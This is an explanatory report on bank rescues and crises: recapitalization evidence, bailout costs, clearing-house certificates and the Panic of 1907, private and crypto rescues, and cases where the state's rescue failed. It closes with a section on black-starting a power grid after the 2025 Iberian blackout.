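Evidence from other countries is mixed on whether recapitalizing banks usually works. Homar and van Wijnbergen (2017), in *Bank recapitalization and economic recovery after financial crises*, studied 69 crises and found that prompt recapitalization shortened recessions. But Jamilov and colleagues, in the work on bank runs discussed earlier, found no link between new capital and smaller losses. *Bank recapitalisation versus firm support* (Haavio, Ripatti and Takalo, 2025) reports that governments recapitalized banks in most of the 151 systemic banking crises between 1970 and 2017, at an average fiscal cost of about 8% of GDP. By comparison, the US Treasury put $205 billion, about 1.4% of GDP, into banks under TARP's main capital programme.

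Timing may explain some of this disagreement. Baron, Laeven and colleagues (2025) examined crises in 46 economies in *Permanent Capital Losses after Banking Crises* and found that bank shares fell sharply at the start and did not recover. The banks' later profits fell by a similar amount, so investors had not simply panicked. Most of the losses came from bad loans rather than hurried sales, and large emergency loans raised the banks' value only slightly and temporarily. Once banks had lost much of their equity, government action usually failed to restore it fully. If that is right, the quick recapitalization of American banks in 2009 was unusual, and other governments may not be able to repeat it.

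### What the rescue cost

A bank rescue can cost a government money even if the banks repay it, because the cost is the price paid for the shares minus what they were worth at the time. Suppose a government pays €100 for shares that have an even chance of returning €130 or €40. They return €85 on average, and a private investor would pay less than that because of the risk. The government has therefore given away at least €15, even if it gets €130 back. Politicians often say that the US bank rescue cost nothing because the banks repaid the money, but the Treasury's profit of about $16 billion on its main purchases of bank shares doesn't establish that.

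Lucas (2019), in *The financial crisis bailouts*, applied this principle to all the American rescues and estimated their direct cost at $498 billion. A companion paper, *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (Lucas, 2019), puts that cost at 3.5% of GDP.

| Rescue | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 311 |
| TARP | 90 |
| Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages | 60 |
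| Federal Reserve | 21 |
| FDIC | 10 |
| Small Business Lending Fund | 6 |

More than 60% of the cost came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose creditors gained the most. Shareholders in the rescued firms gained much less, since many had already lost nearly everything. Most of the $498 billion was a transfer from taxpayers to creditors rather than a loss to the country as a whole, so subtracting it from the output saved would be misleading, but comparing the two is still a useful test of whether the rescue was worthwhile. In Blinder and Zandi's simulations, the financial measures alone added about $3 trillion to GDP between 2009 and 2012. Even if they overestimated that benefit sixfold, it would still have matched the direct cost. The government may still have overpaid, and Lucas (2024), in *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?*, asks whether cheaper policies could have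 achieved the same result.

Lucas's figure leaves out moral hazard, which could have made the rescue more expensive in the long run. The American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025) summarizes somewhat reassuring research on the largest banks by Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu, who found that investors' expectations of another bailout did not rise after the crisis. Stricter laws may have persuaded investors that creditors would bear more of the losses next time. The finding doesn't show how much banks had counted on a rescue before 2008.

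### How large a fall did the response prevent?

The evidence supports a wide range of estimates for how far US GDP would have fallen without any extraordinary measures. A little over 5% is too low, because the models that produce it remove only part of the response. Nearly 14% is possible, but it comes from one model with weak equations for panic, and it assumes the government would have done nothing new for years. Scaling up the actual fall in GDP by the ratio of Reinhart and Rogoff's average to the American figure gives a drop of about 7%. That probably understates the effect of the response, since many of the other countries had rescues too.

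Without the response, it therefore seems most likely that the fall would have been between 6% and 10%, or one and a half to two and a half times the 4% that occurred. A reasonable worst case is 14%, or three and a half times the actual fall. These figures apply to a country whose banks had taken risks under the existing safety net, not to one that had never had a safety net.

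## Can private rescues do the job without the state?

The United States had no central bank between 1836 and 1914, so in a panic its banks relied mainly on one another. They did this mostly through clearing houses, associations that a city's banks had formed to settle cheques. Clearing houses handled two panics after the Civil War well and three badly, and later private rescues have an equally mixed record.

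### How clearing houses lent

At a clearing house, banks add up the cheques they owe one another each day and settle only the difference in cash. In a panic, a bank that owes money there may need the same cash for depositors at its counter. The New York Clearing House let such a bank pay with a loan certificate instead. Hoag (2016), in *Clearinghouse loan certificates as interbank loans in the United States, 1860–1913*, works through a case in which Bank B owes Bank A $200:

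1. Bank B takes bonds or other assets worth at least $267 to a committee of bankers, which lends no more than 75% of their value.
2. The committee gives Bank B a certificate for $200.
3. Bank B hands over the certificate at that day's settlement and keeps its cash. Bank A has to accept it.
4. Bank A earns interest from Bank B, usually at 6% or 7% a year. At 6%, that is $2 over two months.
5. If Bank A owes Bank C money the next day, it can pass the certificate on, and Bank C then earns the interest.
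6. After the panic, Bank B redeems the certificate and gets its bonds back.

If Bank B failed and its bonds fetched only $170, the other members would share whatever part of the missing $30 they couldn't recover from Bank B. *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* (Gorton and Tallman, 2016) examines five panics between 1873 and 1907 and finds no losses on certificates, so the guarantee cost members nothing in those panics.

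Gorton and Tallman think the guarantee in effect turned the members into a single bank. Hoag disagrees, because it covered only the certificates and not the members' deposits, and because each loan really came from whichever bank held the certificate instead of cash. The members didn't always act like a single bank. In 1873 the New York banks also pooled their cash reserves, but never did so again, partly because cautious banks felt they were subsidizing reckless ones. During the panic of 1893, 11 of the 64 members increased their lending by 6.7%, while the other 53 cut theirs by 13.2%.

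The Clearing House also limited what depositors could find out. Its members normally published their accounts every week, but in a panic it released only combined figures, so that nobody could pick out the weakest bank. It examined doubtful members and announced only that they were sound. These announcements could be more favorable than its private view. In November 1881, when there was no panic, it told the newspapers that the Tradesmen's National Bank was "entirely sound". Five days later, in its private minutes, it criticized the bank's weak assets and large loans to its officers, and predicted disaster unless the management changed.

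Certificates reduced the cash banks needed to pay each other, but they created none for the public. When depositors wanted more cash than the banks had, the Clearing House members suspended withdrawals together. Customers could still pay by cheque, but $1 in cash might cost $1.05 in certified cheques. Gorton and Tallman treat this premium as a measure of the fear that the whole Clearing House would fail. Banks resumed cash payments only after the premium had disappeared.

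Correia and colleagues add suspension to their two-threshold model and show that it can save a sound bank. The bank closes temporarily and spends a share τ of its loans' value on an examination that proves it is solvent. A run then destroys it only if θ is below (D − C)/((1 − τ)L). For the earlier bank with €90 of deposits, €20 of cash and €80 of loans, an examination costing 2% lowers the upper threshold from 0.972 to 0.893, close to the 0.875 below which the bank is insolvent even without a run. Suspension can therefore protect a bank almost as well as a central bank loan, but customers can't withdraw their money while the bank is closed.

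Private rescues seem to have worked better when they came quickly. According to the New Bagehot Project's *Broad-Based Emergency Liquidity*, members of the New York Clearing House agreed unanimously to issue certificates in 1884 after runs had closed three members, and the crisis ended without a suspension. In 1890 the clearing house issued $16.65 million of certificates and only one member failed. Bordo judges that the help in 1873, 1893 and 1907 was too little and too late, and that no clearing house could meet a nationwide demand for cash. The successes may also have been easier cases, since the Bank of England's rescue of Barings had contained the trouble in London in 1890.

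### The Panic of 1907

In October 1907 a group of financiers tried and failed to corner the shares of a copper company, and depositors ran on the banks linked to the group. Five of these banks, with $56 million in deposits, belonged to the New York Clearing House. The Clearing House examined them, lent to them and forced the financiers out, and the runs did not spread to other members.

Trust companies had no such protection. They competed with banks for deposits but could also invest in property and shares, and by 1907 they held nearly a third of the city's deposits. The Clearing House had offered them membership in 1903. *The Panic of 1907* (Tallman, 2012) explains that they declined largely because they would have had to keep cash worth 10% of their deposits, less than half the share required of national banks.

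The Knickerbocker Trust, with deposits of $48.8 million, asked the Clearing House for a loan during a run that had begun by 18 October. The Clearing House refused, to save its resources for members. On 21 October the bank that settled Knickerbocker's cheques announced it would stop, and Knickerbocker closed the next day. According to Tallman, the historian Elmus Wicker thinks letting Knickerbocker fail was a mistake that probably made the panic so severe. Frydman and Hilt found in *The Panic of 1907* that runs spread to other trust companies partly because depositors wrongly believed those companies were involved in the scandal.

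The banker J. P. Morgan then organized the help that the Clearing House had not given. When depositors ran on the Trust Company of America, he had its books examined, judged it sound and arranged loans from a few large banks. On 24 October he raised more than $20 million within minutes to keep stockbrokers from defaulting. In early November he summoned the heads of the trust companies to his library and locked the doors until they agreed to put up $25 million for the weakest trusts.

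The Treasury also added more than $40 million in cash to the banking system, but it could spend only its budget surplus, which was almost gone by 25 October. According to *United States*, Runkel's (2022) case study of the Clearing House, neither the Treasury's money nor Morgan's reassured depositors. On 26 October the Clearing House finally issued certificates, and banks across the country restricted withdrawals.

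Fewer than 75 banks and trust companies suspended business because of the panic, compared with more than 500 failures in 1893. But American GDP fell by about 11% in 1908, according to one widely used series, though others show a smaller fall. The panic can't have caused all of the decline, because the recession had already begun in May 1907. Restricting withdrawals kept banks open but harmed their customers, some of whom could not get cash to pay wages, so the small number of failures overstates the rescue's success. In 1913 Congress created the Federal Reserve.

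### Which banks survived runs

Correia and colleagues studied how banks coped with runs before deposit insurance by using language models to search 372 million newspaper articles from 1863 to 1934. They found 3,984 runs on individual banks, and the bank survived in 2,074 of them. Among national banks ranked by their earlier accounts, a run raised the chance of failure by 59 percentage points for the weakest tenth but by about 10 points for the strongest tenth.

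The table gives the share of runs in which newspapers mentioned each response.

| Response | Bank survived | Bank failed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid depositors who asked for their money | 67% | 24% |
| Reassured the public, for instance with a visible delivery of cash | 46% | 14% |
| Received new money from owners or investors | 26% | 29% |
| Borrowed from another bank | 18% | 13% |
| Received help or an examination from a clearing house | 13% | 9% |
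| Closed its doors, at least temporarily | 25% | 91% |

Most banks that survived a run seem to have relied on their own cash and reputation. Newspapers seldom mentioned loans from other banks, but a bank in trouble had good reason to keep them quiet. The table doesn't establish which responses worked, because a bank that runs out of cash can't keep paying depositors. National banks in cities with a clearing house were more likely to survive a run, which suggests that mutual help made some difference.

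Some bank runs began with false information. The First National Bank of Minneapolis suffered one after newspapers confused it with the First National Bank of Memphis. Correia and colleagues identified 53 such runs on national banks. On average, these runs raised a bank's chance of failure by 11 percentage points, but they did not raise it for the strongest third of banks.

The harm to the local economy also depended on the bank's condition. After a run on a weak bank, deposits and lending in the city fell by more than 20%, and manufacturing was about 5% lower a year later. Runs on strong banks had no clear effect on any of these. Correia and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of a run from the effect of the bad news that triggered it. Their manufacturing results cover 30 major cities between 1917 and 1935, but mainly reflect the larger of those cities during the Depression. Comparing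 cities may also miss harm that spreads to places without runs, as the cash shortage of 1907 did.

The share of bank runs that ended in failure rose after the Federal Reserve arrived, from 35% before 1914 to 60% from 1914 to 1928 and 63% from 1929 to early March 1933. The Federal Reserve may have prevented runs on sound banks, so that the remaining runs mostly hit banks that were too weak to save. Or its arrival may have led banks to abandon the arrangements that used to save them. Correia and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. If the second is even partly right, a system that loses its state backstop could do worse than one that never had it, because its members would no longer have the means to rescue one another.

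### Two modern rescues by banks

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund, had about $125 billion of assets and $2.3 billion of capital at the end of August 1998. It had lost most of that capital by late September. The New York Fed invited the fund's main lenders and trading partners to its offices, and on 23 September, 14 of them agreed to put in $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. Eleven paid $300 million each, three paid less, and Bear Stearns refused to contribute.

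LTCM had estimated that its default would cost its 17 largest trading partners between $3 billion and $5 billion. Paying for a rescue was therefore in their own financial interest, especially as they might get the money back. They did get it back, and the fund closed in early 2000. The New York Fed lent nothing, but the Federal Reserve cut interest rates three times that autumn, which helped the markets LTCM had invested in. The state's part may not have been essential, since Warren Buffett, Goldman Sachs and the insurer AIG had made a competing offer for the fund, though it lapsed the same day.

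First Republic, the Californian bank that failed in May 2023, received a larger sum, but it helped much less. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion with it on 16 March, after talks between Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon. Even with that money, its total deposits fell from $176 billion at the end of 2022 to about $104 billion at the end of March, because its other customers withdrew roughly $100 billion.

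The $30 billion was also the wrong kind of help, because it came as deposits and First Republic needed capital. At the end of 2022 the bank's home loans were worth about $19 billion less than the value in its accounts, and its equity was only about $17 billion. Money from new shareholders would have gone largely to covering those losses. On 1 May regulators closed the bank and sold most of it to JPMorgan, at an estimated cost of $13 billion to the deposit insurance fund. The 11 banks got their deposits back. Those deposits had kept First Republic open for six weeks, which may have helped other regional banks by delaying another large failure until the panic had eased.

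### Rescues in crypto markets

Crypto markets have no central bank, and some of their rescues follow rules written into software. MakerDAO is a lending system in which borrowers pledge cryptocurrency and a program auctions it if its price falls too far. On 12 March 2020 the price of ether, the main currency pledged, fell by more than 40%. The network was so congested that few people could bid, and some bidders won ether worth about $8 million in total for nothing. This left the system more than $5 million short. Its rules required it to cover such a shortfall by creating and auctioning new ownership tokens, which diluted the stakes of existing owners. Investors paid about $5.3 million for the new tokens.

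A similar rule failed in May 2022. Holders of TerraUSD, a currency meant to stay at one dollar, could always exchange it for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna tokens. When holders rushed to exchange it, the program created trillions of Luna tokens, which became almost worthless. A reserve fund spent more than $2 billion of bitcoin without stopping the collapse. A rule that automatically issues new tokens works only if people want them. MakerDAO's rule worked because the loss was small and investors still thought the system had a future.

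That summer the crypto exchange FTX acted as a private lender of last resort by offering the lending company BlockFi a $400 million credit line. But FTX had been secretly using its customers' money. It collapsed in November, and BlockFi went bankrupt the same month.

### When private groups can act

A private rescue is easiest when a few firms would bear most of the loss. Suppose a failure would cost ten banks €50 million each, and a rescue would cost €200 million in total. Each bank can pay €20 million to avoid losing €50 million. Each would rather let the others pay, but if one refuses, the remaining nine still gain by paying about €22 million each. If the same total loss fell on 1,000 lenders, each would lose only €0.5 million, and hardly any would think their own refusal mattered. A small group can also pressure members who refuse, as the New York Clearing House could by threatening expulsion.

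The rescuers also need to know what they are paying for. The Clearing House had examined its members for years, whereas FTX's customers and borrowers couldn't check its books. And somebody has to bring rivals together before the money runs out, as Morgan did in 1907 and the New York Fed did in 1998. Whoever does this must be hard to refuse, but doesn't have to supply much of the money.

First Republic's rescuers met all these conditions reasonably well, but their attempt failed because they supplied cash to a bank that needed capital. In 1907, Morgan could move cash from strong institutions to weak ones, but he could not create more when depositors across the country wanted it at once. Private groups are therefore most useful when only one or a few firms are failing and the rest of the system is strong enough to pay.

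## What happened where the state's rescue failed, came late or could not be paid for?

Stopping a systemwide banking crisis usually requires a government or central bank. In five well-known cases the authorities were unwilling to act, acted badly or lacked the means.

| Case | What was missing | Fall in output per head | Years to regain the old peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1930–33 | Willingness to lend | 28.6% | 10 |
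| Indonesia, 1997–98 | A promise that covered large depositors | 15.1% | 8 |
| Argentina, 2001–02 | A currency the central bank could create | 20.9% | 8 |
| Iceland, 2008 | A state big enough for its banks | 12.2% | 11 (forecast) |
| Lebanon, from 2019 | A solvent state and central bank | over 38% (total output) | Not yet |

The first four rows use figures from *Recovery from Financial Crises* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2014). Across the 100 crises in that study, output per head on average fell by 11.5% and took 8.3 years to recover.

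These cases are probably the closest thing to banking crises without a backstop, but all five countries got some help in the end. Governments that can't pay for a rescue also tend to have other problems, such as heavy debts or a collapsing currency, which would have hurt the economy anyway.

### The United States, 1930–33

The Federal Reserve had the means to fight the panics of the early 1930s. It could lend only to member banks and only against certain kinds of collateral, which shut out many small banks, but it could still put cash into the banking system by buying government bonds. It did this on a large scale only once, buying about $1 billion of bonds in spring 1932 before stopping that summer. Some officials, such as those at the St. Louis Fed, thought credit should shrink in a recession. Others worried about losing gold. After Britain left the gold standard in September 1931, the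 New York Fed raised its lending rate from 1.5% to 3.5%, while hundreds of American banks were failing.

More than 9,000 US banks suspended business between 1930 and 1933. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz estimated that shareholders, depositors and other creditors lost about $2.5 billion, or roughly 2.5% of GDP in 1929. Output per head fell by more than a quarter. If bank failures caused much of that fall, they must have done so indirectly, by reducing the supply of money and credit. The public's cash and bank deposits did shrink by about a third.

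The panics ended in March 1933, more than two years after the first one, when President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank for about a week and then reopened those that officials considered sound, with the Fed ready to supply cash.

Only part of the 28.6% fall can be blamed on the missing rescue. No Canadian bank failed in those years, yet output per head in Canada fell by about as much. Some of Canada's losses probably came from the American bank failures, since the United States was one of its main customers. But even in the part of Mississippi where the Fed did lend, wholesale trade fell by more than half, so the depression would probably have been severe even with a prompt rescue.

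Other governments also intervened more during the Depression than its reputation suggests. Metrick and Schmelzing count 137 interventions worldwide between 1929 and 1933. Of these, 71 came in 1931, more than in any other year except 2008. Even so, GDP stayed below its 1929 level throughout the 1930s in about half of the advanced economies that Reinhart (2010) studied.

### Indonesia, 1997–98

On 1 November 1997 the Indonesian government closed 16 banks and promised to repay their depositors up to 20 million rupiah per account, then about $6,000. According to *Indonesia* (George 2022), this set off runs throughout the banking system because large depositors were not fully protected. Someone with 100 million rupiah in another bank now knew that the government was willing to close banks, and that 80 million would be at risk if it closed theirs. The government announced a blanket guarantee on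 26 January 1998, twelve weeks after the closures.

Meanwhile, the central bank was lending heavily to banks that were losing deposits. Depositors could exchange the rupiah they withdrew for dollars, so the loans that kept banks open also helped push down the currency. The rupiah had traded at about 2,400 to the dollar in mid-1997 and passed 10,000 in January 1998. Many companies had borrowed in dollars, so the rupiah cost of their debts more than quadrupled. They could not repay their banks, so banks that had been short of cash now had large losses as well.

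Defaulted loans peaked at about a third of all bank lending. Fane and McLeod (2001), in *Banking Collapse and Restructuring in Indonesia, 1997–2001*, put the net cost of the guarantee to taxpayers at about 40% of a year's GDP. Some of that cost was avoidable. Enoch, Baldwin and colleagues (2001), in their paper *Indonesia*, found that the government had a strategy within months, but that costs exploded because of long delays in carrying it out. Three of them later concluded in *Indonesia's Banking Crisis* (Enoch, Frecaut and Kovanen, 2003) that a blanket guarantee may be indispensable but only buys time.

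Indonesia's neighbours suffered a similar shock and handled their banks better. In 1998 output fell by about 13% in Indonesia, 8% in Thailand, 7% in Malaysia and 5% in South Korea. But Malaysia announced its guarantee in the same month as Indonesia, so the delay can't explain the whole difference. Indonesia also had deadly riots in May 1998, and President Suharto resigned after three decades in power.

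### Argentina, 2001–02

From 1991 Argentina promised to exchange every peso for one US dollar. Its central bank had to back the pesos it issued almost entirely with foreign reserves, so it could not create money freely in a panic. Most bank deposits were in dollars, which the central bank could not create at all. If it lent a bank 100 pesos and the bank's depositors changed them into dollars, its reserves fell by $100. It still lent heavily, and its loans to banks peaked at 22.9% of the banks' deposits and foreign debts, but further lending made the promise to exchange pesos less believable.

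The pattern is common. Metrick and Schmelzing found that emergency lending is less likely where a country has fixed its exchange rate.

In early December 2001 Argentina's government froze most deposits, limiting withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. It defaulted on its debts later that month and gave up the fixed exchange rate in January. It then converted dollar deposits into pesos at 1.40 to the dollar, but most dollar loans at only 1.00. A bank that had taken a $100 deposit and lent it out now owed 140 pesos and was owed only 100. The government gave the banks bonds to cover the gap, which helps explain why rescuing them cost 9.6% of GDP. Depositors also lost money. By mid-2002 a dollar cost more than 3.5 pesos, so 140 pesos would buy less than $40, although the government later adjusted the deposits for inflation.

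Argentina's economy had been in recession since 1998, and only about half of the 20.9% fall in output per head came after the freeze. Uruguay's banks also held mostly dollar deposits, many of them belonging to Argentines, who withdrew them after losing access to their money at home. In August 2002 the United States lent Uruguay $1.5 billion for a few days until money from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) arrived, and the government used the loan to back dollar accounts. Reinhart and Rogoff put Uruguay's fall in output per head at 18.9%, with the same eight-year recovery as Argentina's. Uruguay's rescue came late and its main trading partners were in trouble, but the similarity suggests that a lender with dollars would have prevented only part of Argentina's loss.

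### Iceland, 2008

Iceland's three largest banks, Glitnir, Landsbanki and Kaupthing, all failed within days of one another in October 2008. They had assets worth about ten times the country's GDP and had borrowed mostly in foreign currencies, so the state could not have covered their debts.

On 6 October parliament passed an emergency law that gave depositors priority over the banks' other creditors. Regulators moved domestic deposits and loans into new banks and left the foreign debts with the old ones. The government also promised to protect domestic deposits without limit. A hypothetical country with a GDP of €100 shows why the order of payment mattered. Its banks owe €100 to local depositors and €900 to foreign lenders, but their assets are worth €500.

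| | Local depositors receive | Foreign lenders receive | State pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rescue | €100 | €900 | €500 |
| Everyone shares the loss equally | €50 | €450 | €0 |
| Depositors come first | €100 | €400 | €0 |

A full rescue would cost the state five years of output. Putting depositors first protects them at no cost to the state, because it takes another €50 from foreign lenders.

Some people therefore see Iceland as proof that governments should let banks fail and protect only ordinary depositors. The comparison with Ireland, which guaranteed almost all its banks' debts, partly supports this view. Output per head fell by 12.2% in Iceland and 12.9% in Ireland, so letting the banks default on foreign lenders does not seem to have deepened the recession. Reinhart and Rogoff's early 2014 forecast of an 11-year recovery was too pessimistic. Iceland's total output passed its old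 peak in 2015.

But Iceland's approach was also expensive. Laeven and Valencia put the gross cost of dealing with the banks at 37.6% of GDP in both countries. Iceland's figure includes new capital worth 24.3% of GDP, although the state later recovered much of its money.

Iceland had other advantages. Its currency lost about half its value, which helped exporters and tourism, whereas Ireland used the euro and could not devalue. The IMF and the Nordic countries lent Iceland money. Iceland also protected the currency's remaining value with strict limits on moving money abroad, some of which lasted until 2017. The British and Dutch governments repaid Landsbanki's online customers in their countries and waited years to recover the money.

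Iceland is therefore good evidence that a small country can let its banks default on foreign lenders if it keeps domestic payments working and has outside help. It doesn't show that banks can safely fail without a backstop. Foreign creditors bore most of the losses, and the policy would have been much harder if they had been Icelandic pension funds and households.

### Lebanon, from 2019

For years Lebanon's banks attracted dollar deposits with high interest rates and lent much of the money to the central bank, which used it to support a fixed exchange rate and finance the state. When depositors wanted their dollars back, the central bank could not act as lender of last resort because it was the banks' largest debtor and didn't have the money. The government defaulted on its foreign bonds in March 2020.

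Lebanon's banks closed for two weeks in October 2019 and then set their own limits on withdrawals, with no law requiring them to treat customers equally. Deposits later fell by 45% from $158.9 billion, according to *Financial Sector Indicators*, from the news site of Kataeb, a Lebanese political party. Part of the fall came from the currency's collapse, which made deposits in pounds worth far fewer dollars. The central bank had more than $40 billion of dollar assets before the crisis, but Kataeb's *Lebanon Conflict Likely to Block Deposit Refund Plan* reports that only about $11 billion remained.

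Lebanon's financial system lost about $70 billion, more than three times the country's GDP in 2022, according to an estimate cited by Laeven and Valencia. They record no significant nationalization of banks and no state purchases of bad assets. The World Bank's *Overview* of the country reports that the crisis also wiped out 98% of the Lebanese pound's value and pushed more than a third of the population into poverty.

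Lebanon's output fell by more than 38% between 2019 and the end of 2024, according to the World Bank's *Lebanon's Economic Contraction Deepens, Highlighting Critical Need for Reforms and Key Investments* (2024). Part of the fall was due to war. The World Bank estimated that the economy shrank by 5.7% in 2024 and would have grown by 0.9% without the fighting. On that estimate, the total fall without the fighting would have been about 34%, which still includes the damage from the pandemic and the Beirut port explosion of 2020.

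Seven years after the banks closed their doors, Lebanon still hasn't decided who will bear the losses. One plan would repay the first $100,000 of each depositor's money in cash over four years and the rest in bonds. IMF staff (2026) welcomed a draft law as a first step but said that shareholders and junior creditors must lose their money before depositors lose any. Houssari's *Lebanon hopes to reach preliminary IMF deal as talks on banking crisis* (2026) reports that the country began new talks with the IMF in November 2026 and had not yet passed the law. L'Orient Today's *World Bank sees Lebanese GDP shrinking by more than 6% in 2026* says another war cut that year's growth by 10.4 percentage points. That implies growth of about 4% without the war, so even an economy with unreformed banks can start to recover.

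Within days, Iceland decided who would take the losses, which probably explains part of the difference between the two countries. A government with no money can still end the uncertainty by dividing up the losses. But Iceland's decision was politically easier because most of the losers lived abroad.

### Which governments intervene

Countries that go without a rescue differ systematically from those that get one. Metrick and Schmelzing tested what predicts each kind of intervention in their database. They had complete data for 273 of its 911 crises. Governments were more likely to guarantee bank debts if their countries were richer and more democratic and had less public debt. Richer countries were also more likely to use emergency lending.

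Income also affects the choice of tools. In countries with incomes above $30,000 per person, guarantees and new capital make up more than half of all interventions. In countries below $8,000, the share is less than a quarter, and governments rely mostly on lending and changes to rules, such as closing the banks for a few days. Part of this difference is due to timing, because most of the rich-country crises in the data are recent.

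Governments do more when a crisis is worse, so the database can't show how well the interventions worked, as Metrick and Schmelzing acknowledge. Suppose a severe crisis costs 40% of a year's output without a rescue and 20% with one, and a mild crisis costs 10% without and 5% with. If governments rescue banks only in severe crises, the average loss is 20% in rescued crises and 10% in the others. Comparing those averages would suggest that rescues double the damage, although in this example they halve it.

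A similar problem affects one of the study's results. Losses after crises were larger in richer countries, which also used more guarantees, but the guarantees may have had nothing to do with the larger losses. Laeven and Valencia find the same pattern and suggest that rich countries lose more because their economies depend more on large financial systems. Metrick and Schmelzing also found some evidence of smaller losses in democracies and in countries with flexible exchange rates, but these countries differ from others in many other ways.

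The counts also include plans that were never carried out. If a government sets up an agency to buy bad loans and the agency never buys any, the database still records an intervention. That makes sense for a history of policy, since an announcement alone can calm a panic, but it means that a large number of interventions is not evidence of an effective rescue.

Research on individual crises can avoid some of these problems. In *Banking Crises in Historical Perspective*, Frydman and Xu review studies of pre-1980 crises and conclude that government interventions can reduce the economic damage. The size of the reduction is harder to establish.

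### How much worse were these crises?

By Laeven and Valencia's measure, the four-year shortfall from trend as a share of one year's GDP, the rescued countries look surprisingly bad:

| Rescue failed, late or unaffordable | Loss | Rescue more effective or affordable | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, 2019 | 133.5% | Thailand, 1997 | 109.3% |
| Argentina, 2001 | 71.0% | Ireland, 2008 | 107.7% |
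| Indonesia, 1997 | 69.0% | South Korea, 1997 | 57.6% |
| Iceland, 2008 | 34.5% | Sweden, 1991 | 32.9% |
| | | Malaysia, 1997 | 31.4% |
| | | United States, 2007 | 30.0% |

The median is about 70% on the left and 45% on the right, but the two groups overlap a great deal. One reason is that the measure shows larger losses for countries that were growing fast before the crisis. If output stays flat for four years after a crisis, the total shortfall is about 19% for a country that had been growing by 2% a year and about 69% for one that had been growing by 8%. Thailand and Ireland had both boomed before their crises, and those booms could not have lasted whatever their governments did about the banks.

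The fall in output per head gives a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on an earlier trend. Reinhart and Rogoff put the average fall at 9.6% for crises in advanced economies and 14.8% for those in emerging markets. The fall was about 3 times the relevant average in the United States, 1.3 times in Iceland and 1.4 times in Argentina, and it was no deeper than average in Indonesia. Lebanon's total output fell by about 34%, roughly 2.3 times the emerging-market average, though population changes make that comparison less exact.

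These ratios could be too low or too high. The averages include the first four cases and other crises with little or no rescue, so the average for well-rescued countries alone may be lower. But these five crises are famous partly because they were so bad, and quieter ones without a rescue may not appear on any list. Depression, war and political collapse also caused some of the damage.

A banking crisis without an effective rescue therefore seems likely to reduce output per head by 12% to 35%. Falls in the upper part of that range probably require a further problem, such as a worldwide depression or years of political paralysis. Without one, a reasonable central estimate is 15% to 20%, about one and a half times the usual fall. Recovery times differ less from the average, except in Lebanon. Argentina and Indonesia took 8 years and the United States took 10, close to the average of 8.3, which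 suggests that a failed rescue makes the fall deeper more reliably than it makes the recovery longer.

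## How is a collapsed power grid restarted, and what if the restart fails?

A collapsed grid must get electricity from a neighbouring grid or from its own power stations, and most power stations need electricity before they can start. No authority can simply create that electricity, the way a central bank can create cash for a bank that has run out.

A coal or gas plant depends on pumps, fans, valves and computers that normally run on power from the grid, and a large gas turbine needs a motor to spin it before it can burn fuel. A nuclear reactor that has shut down still needs power to keep its fuel cool. A hydroelectric plant needs far less power to start, because a battery or a small diesel generator can open its gates and the falling water then turns its turbines. A black start, or restart without outside electricity, therefore usually begins with hydro plants or with small gas turbines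 that have their own diesel generators.

### From one generator to a whole grid

The grid operator first opens switches to divide the dead grid into sections, because the first generator could not supply everyone at once. Meanwhile, local distributors contact the authorities and priority customers and prepare their own networks, according to *Zero power on the grid. Now what?*, a guide from the Spanish electricity company Endesa. The restart can fail at this stage if a diesel generator doesn't start or the batteries that work the switches are flat.

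The first plant then sends power along a line to a larger plant, which can use it to start. A line that carries very little current is hard to control. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that a line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and consumes it in proportion to the square of its current. Reactive power does no useful work, but a surplus raises the voltage. A line with very little current has a surplus, so its voltage may climb until protective equipment disconnects it. Switching on a large transformer can also cause a surge of current that shuts down a small generator.

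Operators also have to match supply and demand from second to second. European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, and the frequency falls when customers use more power than the plants produce. If a 100-megawatt hydro plant supplies a section of the grid by itself, with a typical control setting, the frequency falls by 5%, or 2.5 Hz, as the plant's load rises from zero to full.

| Customers connected at once | Fall in frequency | New frequency |
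|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 0.25 Hz | 49.75 Hz |
| 40 MW | 1 Hz | 49 Hz |

If the frequency falls to 49 Hz, automatic equipment in Spain starts cutting customers off again. Reconnecting customers lowers the frequency, and it dips furthest at first because the plant takes a few seconds to respond. Operators therefore reconnect customers in small blocks. A block may use more power than expected, since all its fridges and heaters switch on together after hours without electricity. If rooftop solar panels restart without warning, the block draws less power from the grid than expected.

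A section of the grid running by itself is called an island. Before joining two islands, operators bring their voltages and frequencies close together and wait until their cycles line up. If one island runs at 50.05 Hz and the other at 49.95 Hz, their cycles line up once every ten seconds. Connecting the islands at the wrong moment can damage generators or shut down both islands.

Restarting a grid takes time, partly because large plants start slowly. Shortly before Spain's grid collapsed in April 2025, its operator asked several plants how soon they could connect. The quickest needed an hour and a half, even though the grid was still running.

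### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout cut off about 55 million people in Spain, Portugal and a small part of France. Operators had calmed oscillations in the grid by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, but this reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage. Some plants then disconnected because the voltage was too high. Each disconnection reduced the current in the lines and removed a plant that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The whole grid collapsed within about 90 seconds.

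Automatic systems in both countries cut off customers as designed. They could not stop the collapse because the problem was excess voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Disconnecting customers may even have raised the voltage further by reducing the current in the lines.

The rest of Europe's grid kept running, so France could help almost immediately. Most of the times below come from the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025) and are in Spanish time.

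| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | The grid collapses |
| 12:44 | Power arrives from France at Hernani, in the Basque Country |
| 13:04 | Power arrives from Morocco |
| 13:07 | The first customers, using 31 MW, get electricity back in Irun, near the French border |
| 14:46 | All Spanish nuclear plants have outside power again |
| 15:14 | The first large fuel-burning plant connects |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Two Portuguese plants complete their black starts |
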